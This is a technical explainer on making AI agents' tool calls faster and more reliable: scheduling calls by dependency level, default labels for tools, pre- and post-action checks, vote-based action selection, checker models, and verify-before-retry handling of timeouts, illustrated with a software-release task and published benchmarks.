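Suppose that a model turn takes 3 seconds, a call 2 seconds and a check 2 seconds. The harness runs the checks itself, so they need no extra model turns. (The 80 and 45 seconds given earlier for checked runs assumed that the agent made each check in a turn of its own.)

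| Way of running the release | Model turns | Calls | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 10 × 3 s | 10 × 2 s | none | 50 s |
| One at a time, six writes checked | 10 × 3 s | 10 × 2 s | 6 × 2 s | 62 s |
| By levels | 5 × 3 s | 5 × 2 s | none | 25 s |
| By levels, six writes checked | 5 × 3 s | 5 × 2 s | 4 × 2 s | 33 s |

The checks add 8 seconds instead of 12 when the agent works by levels, because the harness can check the three copies at the same time. Running by levels with every write checked takes 33 seconds, 17 seconds less than running one action at a time with no checks.

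Running calls in parallel saves time and model turns. Shanghooshabad notes that a parallel group takes only as long as its slowest call, but the costs of its calls still add up. If the company pays a fee for each call, it pays ten fees whether the calls run in parallel or in sequence.

### Why the longest chain sets the floor

The longest chain in the release task is A1, A5, A6, A9, A10, where each action after the first needs the one before it. With one model turn per level, the task therefore takes at least 5 × (3 + 2) = 25 seconds, however many calls run at once.

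When actions run by levels, extra actions outside the chain add no time, as long as the services can handle them. With 20 files instead of three, the release has 27 actions, which take 135 seconds one at a time but still take only 25 seconds by levels. An extra action in the chain, such as a virus scan between the copies and the public link, adds 5 seconds either way.

The minimum is lower if the model plans several levels in one turn, using placeholders for results that do not exist yet. Kovalenko and Redchych built a system that runs such plans, and a small model they trained for it succeeded about as often this way as step by step. In their system, an irreversible action has to wait for a later turn, after the user confirms it. One turn could therefore cover A1 to A8, A9 and A10 would each need another, and the unchecked release would take 19 seconds plus the user's time. The agent would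 not see whether A5 had worked before the copies began, so the harness would have to check that itself.

When calls take different lengths of time, running them level by level can take longer than the longest chain, because each level waits for its slowest call. Suppose one chain has a 1-second call followed by a 10-second call, and a separate chain has a 10-second call followed by a 1-second call. Run by levels, the calls take 20 seconds in total. If each call starts as soon as the call it depends on finishes, they take 11 seconds.

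### How well models find dependencies themselves

Much of the work of writing labels would be unnecessary if models could find the dependencies on their own. In *PeakBench*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 workflows of 2 to 15 tool calls each. To find the true dependencies, they ran each workflow in a sandbox, changed the order of its calls and watched for missing inputs and similar failures. People then examined about 100 of the resulting graphs, and about 94% matched the best graph they could work out by hand. The method may still miss conflicts like the one over the maintenance page, where every call succeeds and only the final state is wrong.

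Each model read the request and the tool descriptions, then listed which calls had to come before others. The main score, edge F1, combines the share of the model's listed dependencies that are correct with the share of the true dependencies it found, and a perfect answer scores 1. GPT-5 scored highest at 0.839, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.807. GPT-4.1 scored lowest at 0.663, and the other five scored between 0.69 and 0.77. GPT-5's lists needed 0.42 corrections on average, so more than half must have needed none. Stronger models released since then probably do better.

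The table that introduced the release task implies eleven arrows. A model that found nine of them and added two false ones would score 0.82 on the same measure.

F1 gives false and missing arrows similar weight, but their consequences are very different. A false arrow from A6 to A7 would make the second copy wait for the first, which adds a level and 5 seconds. If the arrow from A9 to A10 were missing, A10 would seem to need only the lookup results, and the agent would email the customers while it was still creating the folder. A model's graph is therefore safer to use with a fixed rule that each irreversible action runs alone, after everything before it in the plan has finished and passed its checks.

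A developer can test whether two actions labelled independent really are by running them in both orders on copies of the same data and comparing the final states. Chen and colleagues found their true order in much the same way. This test would also expose the conflict over the maintenance page.

### Independent calls can overload a machine

Calls that don't depend on one another may still compete for the same memory or processor. In the second half of PeakBench, the models received the correct dependency graph and had to choose when to start each call. A simulator then replayed their schedules on three sizes of machine. Chen and colleagues measured overload by how far demand exceeded capacity and for how long, so needing twice the available memory for one second counts as 1.

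| Schedule | Time for the calls | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Each call starts as soon as its prerequisites finish | 8.62 s | 5.87 |
| One call at a time | 15.19 s | 2.93 |
| Best fixed rule that takes capacity into account | 9.13 s | 2.93 |

Running one call at a time still causes some overload, because some calls are too big for the smaller machines even on their own. The fixed rule causes the same amount of overload and takes only half a second longer than the fastest schedule. Starting every call as early as possible overloaded the smallest machine most, with a score of 11.9, and the largest hardly at all, with 0.6. The simulator assumes that calls run no slower on an overloaded machine. In practice they would slow down or crash, so the fastest schedule probably has a smaller advantage than the table shows.

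The models did worse than the fixed rule. Without information about resources, they spread the calls out, taking between 11.2 and 13.3 seconds, and still had overloads of 3.5 to 4.6. Models that were good at finding dependencies were not noticeably better at this. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given each call's duration and resource needs and the machine's capacity, it nearly matched the rule, at 9.11 seconds and an overload of 2.94. In a separate test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, giving it only the durations made no difference, while adding processor and memory needs raised the share of schedules that stayed within capacity from 75% to 88%. The harness can easily limit how much runs at once, so there is little reason to leave this to the model.

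### How many calls can run in parallel

The release task is unusually well suited to parallel dispatch. Five of its ten actions (A2, A3, A4, A7 and A8) can each run at the same time as the action before it. If every turn and call takes the same time, the share of time saved equals the share of such actions, so the release falls from 50 seconds to 25.

The share is much lower in other tasks. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) puts it at only 15 to 25% of tool calls in GAIA and SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. At that rate, parallel dispatch would save 7.5 to 12.5 seconds of a 50-second task. This estimate is rough at best, because the paper is about another way of saving time and mentions the share only in passing. It may also be too low, because the paper compares each call only with the one immediately before it. An agent may be able to run a call several places earlier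 if nothing in between affects it.

In PeakBench, starting calls as early as possible took 43% less time than running them one at a time. But the researchers generated those workflows to include parallel branches and don't claim their mix represents real requests. Bai and colleagues' lower figure is probably closer to what a coding or research agent would save. Such an agent often can't list its actions in advance, because it chooses each one after reading the previous result. It can still use the labels by applying the conflict test to the calls the model requests in a single turn.

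### What to do with unlabelled tools

When the model requests several calls in one turn, the harness has to decide whether to run them together. If a tool has no label, the harness needs a default.

MuninAI, a research assistant that scientific groups can run on their own computers, runs tools in parallel unless they are marked to run one at a time. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) report in *MuninAI* that 11 of the system's 45 tools are marked this way, including those that save documents or store memories. They made parallel execution the default because it makes labelling mistakes easier to notice. If a developer forgets to mark a new tool that changes data, Fischer and colleagues expect the next integration test to reveal a duplicate write or a lost update. Under the opposite default, forgetting to mark a tool as safe to run in parallel only makes the system slower, and there is no error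 to investigate.

This reasoning works for a small set of tools that one team writes and tests, but it is weaker elsewhere. Whether two calls collide depends on their timing, so a test can pass many times before it fails once. A test can detect a lost update only by comparing the final data with the expected data, and the agent gets no error. Fischer and colleagues leave their other 34 tools unmarked because those tools are read-only or idempotent, but idempotent writes can still conflict.

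Some agent systems instead run tools one at a time by default. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, tools that a developer adds run one at a time unless they are labelled read-only. Built-in tools for editing files and running commands always run one at a time. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, also runs one call at a time by default. Its documentation describes parallel execution as experimental and warns of race conditions between tools that share data. Strands Agents, another toolkit, instead runs all the calls from a turn together by default.

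| Default | What a forgotten label causes | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel unless marked | duplicate, lost or misordered writes | a test of the final data, or a user's complaint |
| Sequential unless marked | a slower run | a measurement of how long calls wait |

The delay from a sequential default is often small. In the release task, the agent can still request the three copies in one turn, and the harness runs them one after another. This takes 29 seconds instead of 25. If the lookups have no labels either, the release takes 35 seconds, which is still well below 50 because the agent saves the same five model turns. For tools that can change anything important, avoiding corrupted data is worth a few seconds of delay.

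This default prevents collisions, but the model receives no results until the whole group has run, so it isn't sequential execution in the full sense.

Many tools now come with labels through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside software. The labels can show whether a tool is read-only, destructive or idempotent (safe to repeat), and whether it deals with outside parties. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain that agent software should assume an unlabeled tool writes data, may destroy it and is not safe to repeat. They add that many providers supply no labels and that agent software varies in how strictly it applies these assumptions.

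The labels are only hints, and nothing enforces them. A provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, therefore says that agent software should never base decisions about using tools on labels from providers it does not trust. This includes deciding to run two calls at the same time because both are labeled read-only.

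Even accurate labels can't replace footprints, because they don't name the data that a tool touches. They can't show that two copies go to different files, or that two tools with different names change the same account. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found the labels common but too coarse to describe what a call does. A harness that relies on these labels can safely run trusted reads together if nothing is changing the data at the same time. To run writes together, it needs footprints from someone who knows the tools.

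## Checking each action before and after it runs

Actions can fail even when they run in the right order, so the agent still needs checks between stages. The harness can check an action before running it or check its effects afterwards. It can also generate several proposals with the model and run the one that most of them agree on. Fixed code can test whether a command is well formed, a read can show the state of the outside world, and a second model can evaluate the action where neither is enough.

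| Check | In the release task | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | test that A6's destination exists | malformed commands, missing destinations | a correct command that has no effect |
| After the action | list the folder that A5 should have created | silent failures that show up in what it reads | faults it doesn't test for; it also comes too late for an irreversible action |
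| Vote on proposals | ask the model three times what A5 should contain | occasional slips | errors the model makes every time, and faults in the release system |

### Commands that cannot run as written

Althoubi measured how well fixed code can check shell commands before they run, using 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. The 1,986 valid commands come from a public collection of examples. Althoubi altered valid commands to make four equal groups of invalid ones, each with a different error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option (such as `--colour` for a tool that doesn't have it) or an invalid short option.

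The checker has the shell parse the command without running it, checks whether the program is installed, and compares each option with those in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught every error of their kind and raised no false alarms. The option check caught 91.6% of invalid options and caused all 198 false alarms, each time because the checker had failed to extract a real option from the help text.

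Althoubi then let the checker abstain on options with one dash and several letters, such as `-xf`, which may be one option or two combined. False alarms fell to 7.0%, and the checker still caught 95.8% of the invalid commands.

Some of these results follow from how Althoubi built the test. The same two tools that confirmed broken syntax and missing programs also did the checking, so they were almost certain to catch these errors. Abstaining didn't reduce the number of errors caught because no invalid command in the test had an option of that kind. Four-fifths of the commands were invalid, whereas most of an agent's commands are valid. If 1 in 100 is invalid, the checker flags about seven valid commands for every invalid one it catches, even with abstention. Althoubi's answer is to block a command only if it fails the syntax or program check, and to let one with a doubtful option run with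 a warning. Only 42 commands in the study came from a real model, and all were valid, so the study gives no estimate of how many real errors the checker would catch.

Many of the invalid commands would have failed visibly without the check, since the shell reports a missing program. Checking first is more useful when the agent sends several commands at once, because the harness can reject the whole group before any of them changes anything. The check takes only about 2.6 milliseconds per command once the checker has read the tool's help text.

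A well-formed command can still fail, as `mkdir` seems to have done in the Gemini CLI incident. Althoubi proposes other checks for these cases, such as confirming that a path exists and is writable, or that a web request's arguments have the right form. A path check before `move` uses the same read as a check after `mkdir`, so an agent that works one action at a time can often use one read for both.

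### Edits that change the wrong lines

The second half of Althoubi's study covers 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi worked out what the finished file should look like, then changed the indentation or moved the target by adding or deleting lines above it. This imitates a file that has changed since the agent read it. Because the right result was known in advance, Althoubi could count silent failures directly.

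| How the edit identifies its target | Correct after a change to the file | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff (quotes the lines around the change) | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

After a shift of one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quote exact text often failed too, but visibly, so the agent could reread the file and try again. Replacing a whole function by name silently went wrong in 12.7% of cases even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

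Closest-match editing seems like a good compromise for single-place edits, but when an edit changes several places at once, each place has less text to match and silent failures rise to 39%. Even exact quoting fails silently about 2% of the time if the quoted text appears twice and the tool takes the first match.

Althoubi built a stricter tool that accepts an inexact match only if its similarity is at least 90% and clearly higher than the next-best match's, and otherwise rejects the edit. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of edits to changed files, compared with 98% for closest-match editing. After each rejection, the agent needs at least one more turn. The extra turns are worthwhile for a file with no tests, but perhaps not for one where tests would soon reveal a bad edit.

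### Sending several edits to one file

Suppose the agent reads a file and requests two edits in the same turn. One inserts a line after line 10 and the other replaces lines 40 to 52. If the harness makes the insertion first, the text the agent wanted to replace moves to lines 41 to 53, and the second edit overwrites the wrong lines. Running the edits one after the other doesn't prevent this, because the agent wrote both before it saw the result of either.

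Line numbers are safe if the agent rereads the file between edits, or if the harness applies edits from the bottom of the file up, so that no edit moves the target of a later one. Quoting the text to be replaced is simpler, because the second edit still works if the first has moved that text, and fails visibly if the first has changed it.

Running both edits at the same time is unsafe even with quoting. Many editing tools read the whole file, change their own copy and save it. If two of them start from the same version, the one that saves last erases the other's change, and both report success. The agent can still request the edits together, but the harness should apply them one at a time.

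### What must be true after A5

A check after an action needs a postcondition, which is a statement that must be true of the outside world if the action worked. The obvious one for A5, which creates the release record and its folder, is "the folder exists". This would catch the missing folder from the earlier example, but it would also be true in several cases where A5 had failed:

- The folder is left over from an abandoned attempt and still contains old files.
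- The folder is there, but the record points to a different one.
- The record lacks the release notes or has the wrong list of customers.
- The agent isn't allowed to save files in the folder.

A stronger postcondition rules these out:

1. There is exactly one release record for the version number that A1 returned.
2. The record contains the file locations, release notes and customers that A2 to A4 returned.
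3. The folder named in the record exists, is empty and accepts new files.
4. The public link still points to the previous version.

The last line covers something A5 should not have changed. Looking for the folder before A5 runs also helps, because if it was already there, finding it afterwards doesn't show that A5 worked. Fixed code can make all these comparisons without a model. The reads don't depend on one another, so the harness can run them at the same time.

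In the earlier example, the check has to look in the place where A6 will put its file. The release system saved the record and replied "created" but made no folder. That reply came from the system that had failed, and reading the record back would only have confirmed that the record was there.

Even the stronger postcondition compares A5 only with what the agent looked up. If A4 returned last year's customers, the record will match them and the check will pass. A separate check on A4 could catch this error, for example by confirming that someone has updated the list this month. A postcondition can also be too strict. If the release system puts an index file in every new folder, the postcondition "is empty" will fail every time, and "contains none of the three release files" would be better.

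"The folder holds three files" is a weak test for A6 to A8, because three empty files would pass it. The harness can compare each copy with its original using a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. After A9, it can download the files through the public link, as a customer would. Before A10 runs, it needs to check the link, the text of the email and the number of recipients. The postconditions are also useful if a request times out and the agent cannot tell whether the action happened.

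### Screenshots as checks

An agent that operates a desktop with a mouse and keyboard can check its work by looking at the screen. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result. It suggests instructing Claude to take a screenshot after each step, state whether the step worked, and continue only after confirming that it did.

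The current version of the tool also lets Claude request a short series of actions in one turn, such as clicking on a search box, typing a query and taking a screenshot. The developer's software runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Claude then sees which actions succeeded, which one failed and which never ran. The search example takes one model turn instead of three and still ends with a screenshot that Claude can check.

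Stopping at the first failure helps only when the failure is visible. According to Anthropic, the software can return "OK" for a click that missed the search box, and the query then goes into whatever was selected before. The final screenshot should reveal the mistake, which is soon enough for a search but may be too late for an order form. A series should therefore end before any irreversible click, so that Claude can examine the screen first. For consequential actions that need a person's approval, Anthropic tells developers to ask before each action in the series, because one turn can complete a whole procedure.

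A screenshot is also only as reliable as what the program displays, so an on-screen "Saved" message is the same kind of evidence as the release system's "created".

### Voting on the next action

Voting addresses a different problem, which is that the model sometimes chooses the wrong action. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was far from the best available at the time.

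For each move, MAKER gives the model the rules, the previous move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the position it leads to. It repeats the question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. With *k* = 3, three matching answers settle the matter at once, but if one of the first votes is wrong, the right answer needs four. Let *p* again be the chance that a single answer is right. In the worst case all wrong answers agree with one another, and the chance that the right answer wins is:

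1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. At *p* = 0.999, a run of a million moves without voting would almost certainly fail. A lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. If *p* were 0.99, a lead of three would give 34%, and a lead of four would give 99%.

Each move takes about *k* / (2*p* − 1) answers on average, which is just over three here, or about 3.15 million for the whole puzzle. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At *p* = 0.999, a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of four to have a 95% chance of success. MAKER requests the first three answers for each move in parallel, so voting adds little delay. These parallel requests are safe even though every move depends on the one before, because an answer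 changes nothing until the system accepts it.

The low cost depends on voting on one move at a time, because long answers rarely match exactly. At *p* = 0.99, the formulas imply that voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about 17,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

They also assume that repeated answers fail independently, which was not quite true. Meyerson and colleagues found that wrong answers were more likely to coincide when the model had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards long or badly formatted answers and requests new ones. One move still took 18 votes, because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If the right answer has less than an even chance, voting makes a right move even less likely. At *p*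 = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right move to 23%.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the prompt contains a procedure that determines every move, so there is one right answer and a program can tell whether two answers match. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, describes its focus as "flawless execution of a known plan". But agents often have several good next steps, and in those cases a split vote need not mean that any of them is wrong.

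The moves were also never carried out, so no tool could fail. In the release task, all three proposals for A5 could be correct and the folder could still be missing. Voting makes a wrong action less likely, but the agent still needs to check a postcondition to catch a silent failure.

*Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to ordinary tool calls. At each step, the model independently proposes several calls. If they all agree, the harness runs the call. Otherwise, it takes the majority or asks the model to choose. On BFCL-V3, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks with tools, this sampling improved accuracy substantially. Majority voting was more accurate and steadier than letting the model choose, and a few samples worked about as well as many. Prompts that told the model to reflect before each call helped much less, and sometimes lowered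 accuracy.

Their complete system, KATE, raised the average score of the model Qwen3-8B by 15% compared with calling tools directly. KATE also gives the model examples of earlier successful tasks, so voting accounts for only part of the gain. Hao and colleagues consider majority voting less suitable for agents that act by writing code, because two programs can do the same thing with different code. A harness could instead run each program on a copy of the data and compare the results, though this takes more computation than comparing two short calls.

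### Does a judge model share the agent's blind spots?

A second model can judge things that are hard to test with fixed code, such as whether the release notes describe the right version. However, it may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if it is the same model reading the same history. The move that took 18 votes shows how persistent such a mistake can be.

Better evidence can make up for this. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for agents that analyse data over many dependent questions. The checker records the current constraints, the version of each variable and which results depend on which. It tests new results by running code and reports any inconsistency, with its cause, to the agent. For example, if the user revises a cost figure, the checker can trace which earlier results used the old one.

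On LongDS, a benchmark with 2,225 such questions, the checker raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 44.5% to 54.1%. The checker is a specially trained version of Qwen3-8B, a model that answers only 3.5% of the questions correctly when it does the analysis itself. So a checker can help an agent even if it is much weaker than the agent, as long as it can test the results. Some of the gain probably comes from the checker reminding the agent of earlier results rather than from catching errors.

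Accuracy in other versions depended on the checker's record. When the checker gave hints based only on the history, without keeping a record or testing results against it, accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than with no checker. A version with free-form notes reached 43.2%, and an untrained checker with the full record reached 47.5%. A second model that judges only from the same history is therefore a poor substitute for a check that reads or runs something.

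### When false alarms cost more than errors

A judge that is right most of the time can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict during a task whether the agent would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model rated the step from the failing run as riskier 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the history.

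On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the model MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without the critic and at most 38.5% with it. On GAIA its success rate fell from 46.7% to 16.7% or less. Two other models lost much less, but none of the three did better with the critic on either benchmark.

A needless interruption can derail a run that was going well. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first or second step, when the agent already had a correct answer and then abandoned it. On HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B scored 57% without the critic, 51% with it, and 49% when the harness interrupted the agent just as often but at random, so most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves.

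Let *F* be the share of tasks the agent fails without a checker, *R* the share of those that the checker rescues, and *D* the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The checker helps if

*F* × *R* > (1 − *F*) × *D*, or equivalently *F* > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before turning on a checker. In their trial with Qwen3-8B on the household tasks of ALFWorld, *F* was 0.89, *R* was 0.12 and *D* was 0.56. *F* was above the threshold of 0.82, so the checker should help, and in the full test its best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of *D* is rough, because an agent that fails this often succeeds on only about five of 50 tasks.

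A checker helps a reliable agent only if it rarely causes good work to fail. Without a checker, the release fails about 9.6% of the time. Even if a checker prevented 60% of those failures, it would increase the overall failure rate if it caused more than 6.4% of the otherwise successful releases to fail.

These results are strong evidence against vague warnings but weaker evidence against postconditions. The critic predicted the outcome of the whole task without identifying a specific fault to fix, whereas a failed postcondition gives the agent a fact it can confirm, such as a missing folder. But detail alone isn't enough. When the agent's own model explained each warning, Qwen3-8B recovered from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax-M2.1 fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

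Two precautions make false alarms less harmful. The harness can repeat the read before it prompts the agent to repair anything, since a folder may take a moment to appear. The repair can also be designed to do nothing if the action worked, for example by creating the folder only if it is missing.

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the gain from a critic that never raised a false alarm. On HotPotQA, it would have added 4 to 8 percentage points, compared with 7 to 11 from running each task twice and always picking the better answer. Running a task twice works for answering questions, but a release agent can't do this on the real system because it would email every customer twice.

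### When a check is worth its cost

Success rates treat every failure as equally bad, but a wrong email to all customers costs far more than a failed search. A check is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its own cost plus the cost of its false alarms:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *C* + *p* × *f* × *H*

*L* is the loss avoided by catching the error now, *C* is the cost of running the check, *f* is the chance that the check flags a correct action, and *H* is the cost of each false alarm. The table applies this to the release task with *p* = 0.99, using dollar amounts invented for illustration.

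| Check | *d* | *L* | Average gain | *C* | *f* | *H* | Average cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tests A5's postcondition | 0.9 | $200 | $1.80 | $0.01 | 0.02 | $0.50 | $0.02 | yes |
| A judge model reviews A5 from the history | 0.5 | $200 | $1.00 | $0.05 | 0.10 | $20 | $2.03 | no |
| A person reviews the emails before A10 | 0.9 | $2,000 | $18.00 | $5.00 | 0.02 | $5 | $5.10 | yes |
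| A person reviews the emails after A10 | 0.9 | $100 | $0.90 | $5.00 | 0.02 | $5 | $5.10 | no |

The judge model fails the test because of its false alarms. Each one costs $20, assuming that a needless repair sometimes damages a good release. If the repair were harmless and cost only $0.50, the average cost would drop to about $0.10 and the judge would be worth using.

*L* is how much is saved by catching an error now instead of later. If the copying tool stops when the folder is missing, checking for the folder after A5 saves only a wasted call. If the tool continues anyway, the same check can save the whole release. Checks are most valuable after actions that can fail silently and before actions that nobody can undo.

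The rule also shows when Althoubi's option check is worthwhile. With abstention, the check wrongly flags 7% of valid commands. If the agent spends one three-second turn on each false alarm, the check adds an average of 0.21 seconds per command. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 has an invalid option that would silently do damage. The check catches 91.6% of these, so it saves time overall if the damage would take more than about four minutes to repair.

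## Recovering when the result of an action is unknown

Checking an action is simple when the agent has received a reply, but sometimes no reply comes. Suppose the release agent sends A10, the email to customers, and the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds (a timeout). The agent knows that something went wrong, but not whether the emails went out.

### What can lie behind a timeout

Some failures are clear. If the harness never manages to connect to the email service, nothing can have happened. But a connection that breaks partway through leaves the sender unsure whether the operation succeeded, as Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article by the payments company, explains. If the company has 200 customers, A10 could be in any of four states:

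| Hidden state | What has happened | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | the request never reached the email service | send all 200 emails |
| Done, reply lost | all 200 customers have the email | nothing |
| Still under way | the request is in a queue and the emails will go out later | nothing |
| Partly done | 120 customers have the email and the service has stopped | send the other 80 |

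A general server error is just as ambiguous, because the service may have failed after doing the work. A network can also deliver one request twice, causing the service to carry it out twice. The agent then gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate.

Searching the Sent folder may not show whether the emails were sent. Many services update their search indexes and database copies in the background, so a write takes time to become visible. If sent emails take up to two minutes to appear, an empty folder is consistent with all four states: the emails never went, they have yet to go, or some or all of them have gone but don't show yet. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) conclude in *RetryBench* that a retry is justified only if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that repeating the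 request does no harm.

Without such proof, each of the obvious responses is a gamble:

| Response to the timeout | If not done | If done, reply lost | If still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the emails again | one email each | two emails each | two emails each |
| Assume that they went out | no email | one email each | one email each |
| Send a note saying "please ignore our last email" | a note about an email nobody received | an email, then the note | the note, then the email |

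Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe the same three errors with an unpaid invoice. The agent can pay the invoice twice, record a payment that was never made, or request a refund of a payment that was never made. A refund tool avoids the last error if it looks up the payment itself and issues a refund only if it finds one. They add that databases that share a transaction have a procedure for settling an unknown outcome. An outside tool doesn't take part in such a procedure, so its outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to check it.

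### Checking before trying again

The standard precaution is called verify-before-retry. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give a version that the harness can run without involving the model:

1. Before sending the action, prepare a test of its postcondition and an idempotency key, which is a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request.
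2. Send the action with the key.
3. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, accept it.
4. If the reply is ambiguous or missing, wait for a moment, and for longer each time this step comes round.
5. Test the postcondition using reads only. If it is true, carry on without sending the action again. If it is false, send the action again with the same key. If the result is "unknown", change nothing and go back to step 4.
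6. Stop when the permitted number of attempts runs out.

The "unknown" verdict is for results that may not be visible yet. If the Sent folder can lag by two minutes and is empty ten seconds after a timeout, the verdict should be "unknown", because treating it as "false" would cause a duplicate. The test also has to detect partial work, since "the folder contains the announcement" is already true when 120 of the 200 emails have gone.

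The published procedure returns "failure" when the attempts run out, even if the last verdict was "unknown". Reporting "unknown" would be safer, because someone who reads "failure" may send the emails again by hand.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulator with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The agent had two tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They made 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, the chance of a timeout was 35% and the chance of delayed visibility was 25%.

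| Task, at the highest fault level | Success without the procedure | With it | Duplicates without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome message | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The fall in duplicates is too large to be chance, but the comparison is tilted in the procedure's favor. The other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so it may have done worse than an agent left to its own judgement. A perfect score in 25 runs is also compatible with a true success rate just under 90%. Since 100% of runs succeeded while 20% contained a duplicate, the measure of success must have allowed some duplicates.

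A separate trial on the welcome message, at the medium fault level, tested the parts of the procedure. Retrying without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Checking without retrying succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%. Checking and then retrying succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%, so adding retries did not improve the results. One likely reason is that the simulator's timeouts occur after the service has received the request, when a retry usually has nothing left to fix. If most timeouts occurred before the request reached the service, an agent that never retried would leave many tasks unfinished.

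### Why a check can't settle every case

The largest study of this problem is by Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Li built a simulation of six services, including email, billing and social media, and kept a record of every effect, so that a duplicate counted even if the agent later undid it. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in three production harnesses and a minimal one. The six frontier models produced duplicates at very different rates depending on the fault:

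| What went wrong | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Timeout, but the write had worked and only the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| Server error, although the write had worked | 8% |
| Timeout while the request was still under way | 56% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% |

These are percentages of the episodes in which Li caused that fault, so they don't measure how often agents produce duplicates in ordinary use.

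When only the reply was lost, the models nearly always checked before retrying, saw that the write had worked and moved on. Checking first failed when the request was still being processed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a product on LinkedIn, and its post timed out. It listed the recent posts, did not find it, posted again, confirmed that the new post was there and reported the task as completed. The original post then appeared too, 90 seconds after Claude sent it.

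A timeline for A10 shows why more careful checking would not have helped. Assume that the Sent folder is always up to date.

| Time since the timeout | If the request never arrived | If the request is still under way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | the agent finds the Sent folder empty | the agent finds the Sent folder empty |
| 20 seconds | the agent sends the emails again and customers get one | the agent sends the emails again and customers get one |
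| 90 seconds | nothing more happens | the original emails go out and customers have two |

Until it retries, the agent sees the same things in both cases. It has no basis for acting differently, so its choice is right in only one of them.

Li's first proposition shows that waiting longer doesn't remove the problem for a write that isn't idempotent and takes no key. Suppose that an agent decides only from what it observes, and that it always finishes the task within some time *T* when a request never arrives. To finish, it must send the request again before *T* is up. Now suppose instead that the original request is still under way. However long *T* is, the request's delay could be longer than *T* plus the time a write takes to become visible. Every read before the retry then returns what it would have returned if the request had never arrived, so the agent retries here too, and the original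 request later creates a duplicate.

An agent can get around this result in two ways. If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than a time Δ and that writes become visible within a time λ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then trust what it reads. Few services publish a figure for Δ. The agent can also accept that it may not finish the task, and stop or ask a person when it can't tell whether the request took effect. Li found 84 episodes in which a request was delayed and the agent never resent it, and 99% of these ended without a duplicate or an omission.

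Agents that waited before resending a request usually counted the wait from the wrong moment. In 123 episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request, and all of them ended in a duplicate. Almost all involved a service where writes take time to appear. The agents counted that time from the error message, but it starts only when the service carries out the request. If the service does so after 90 seconds and the result takes two minutes to appear, a check isn't reliable until three and a half minutes after the agent first sent the request.

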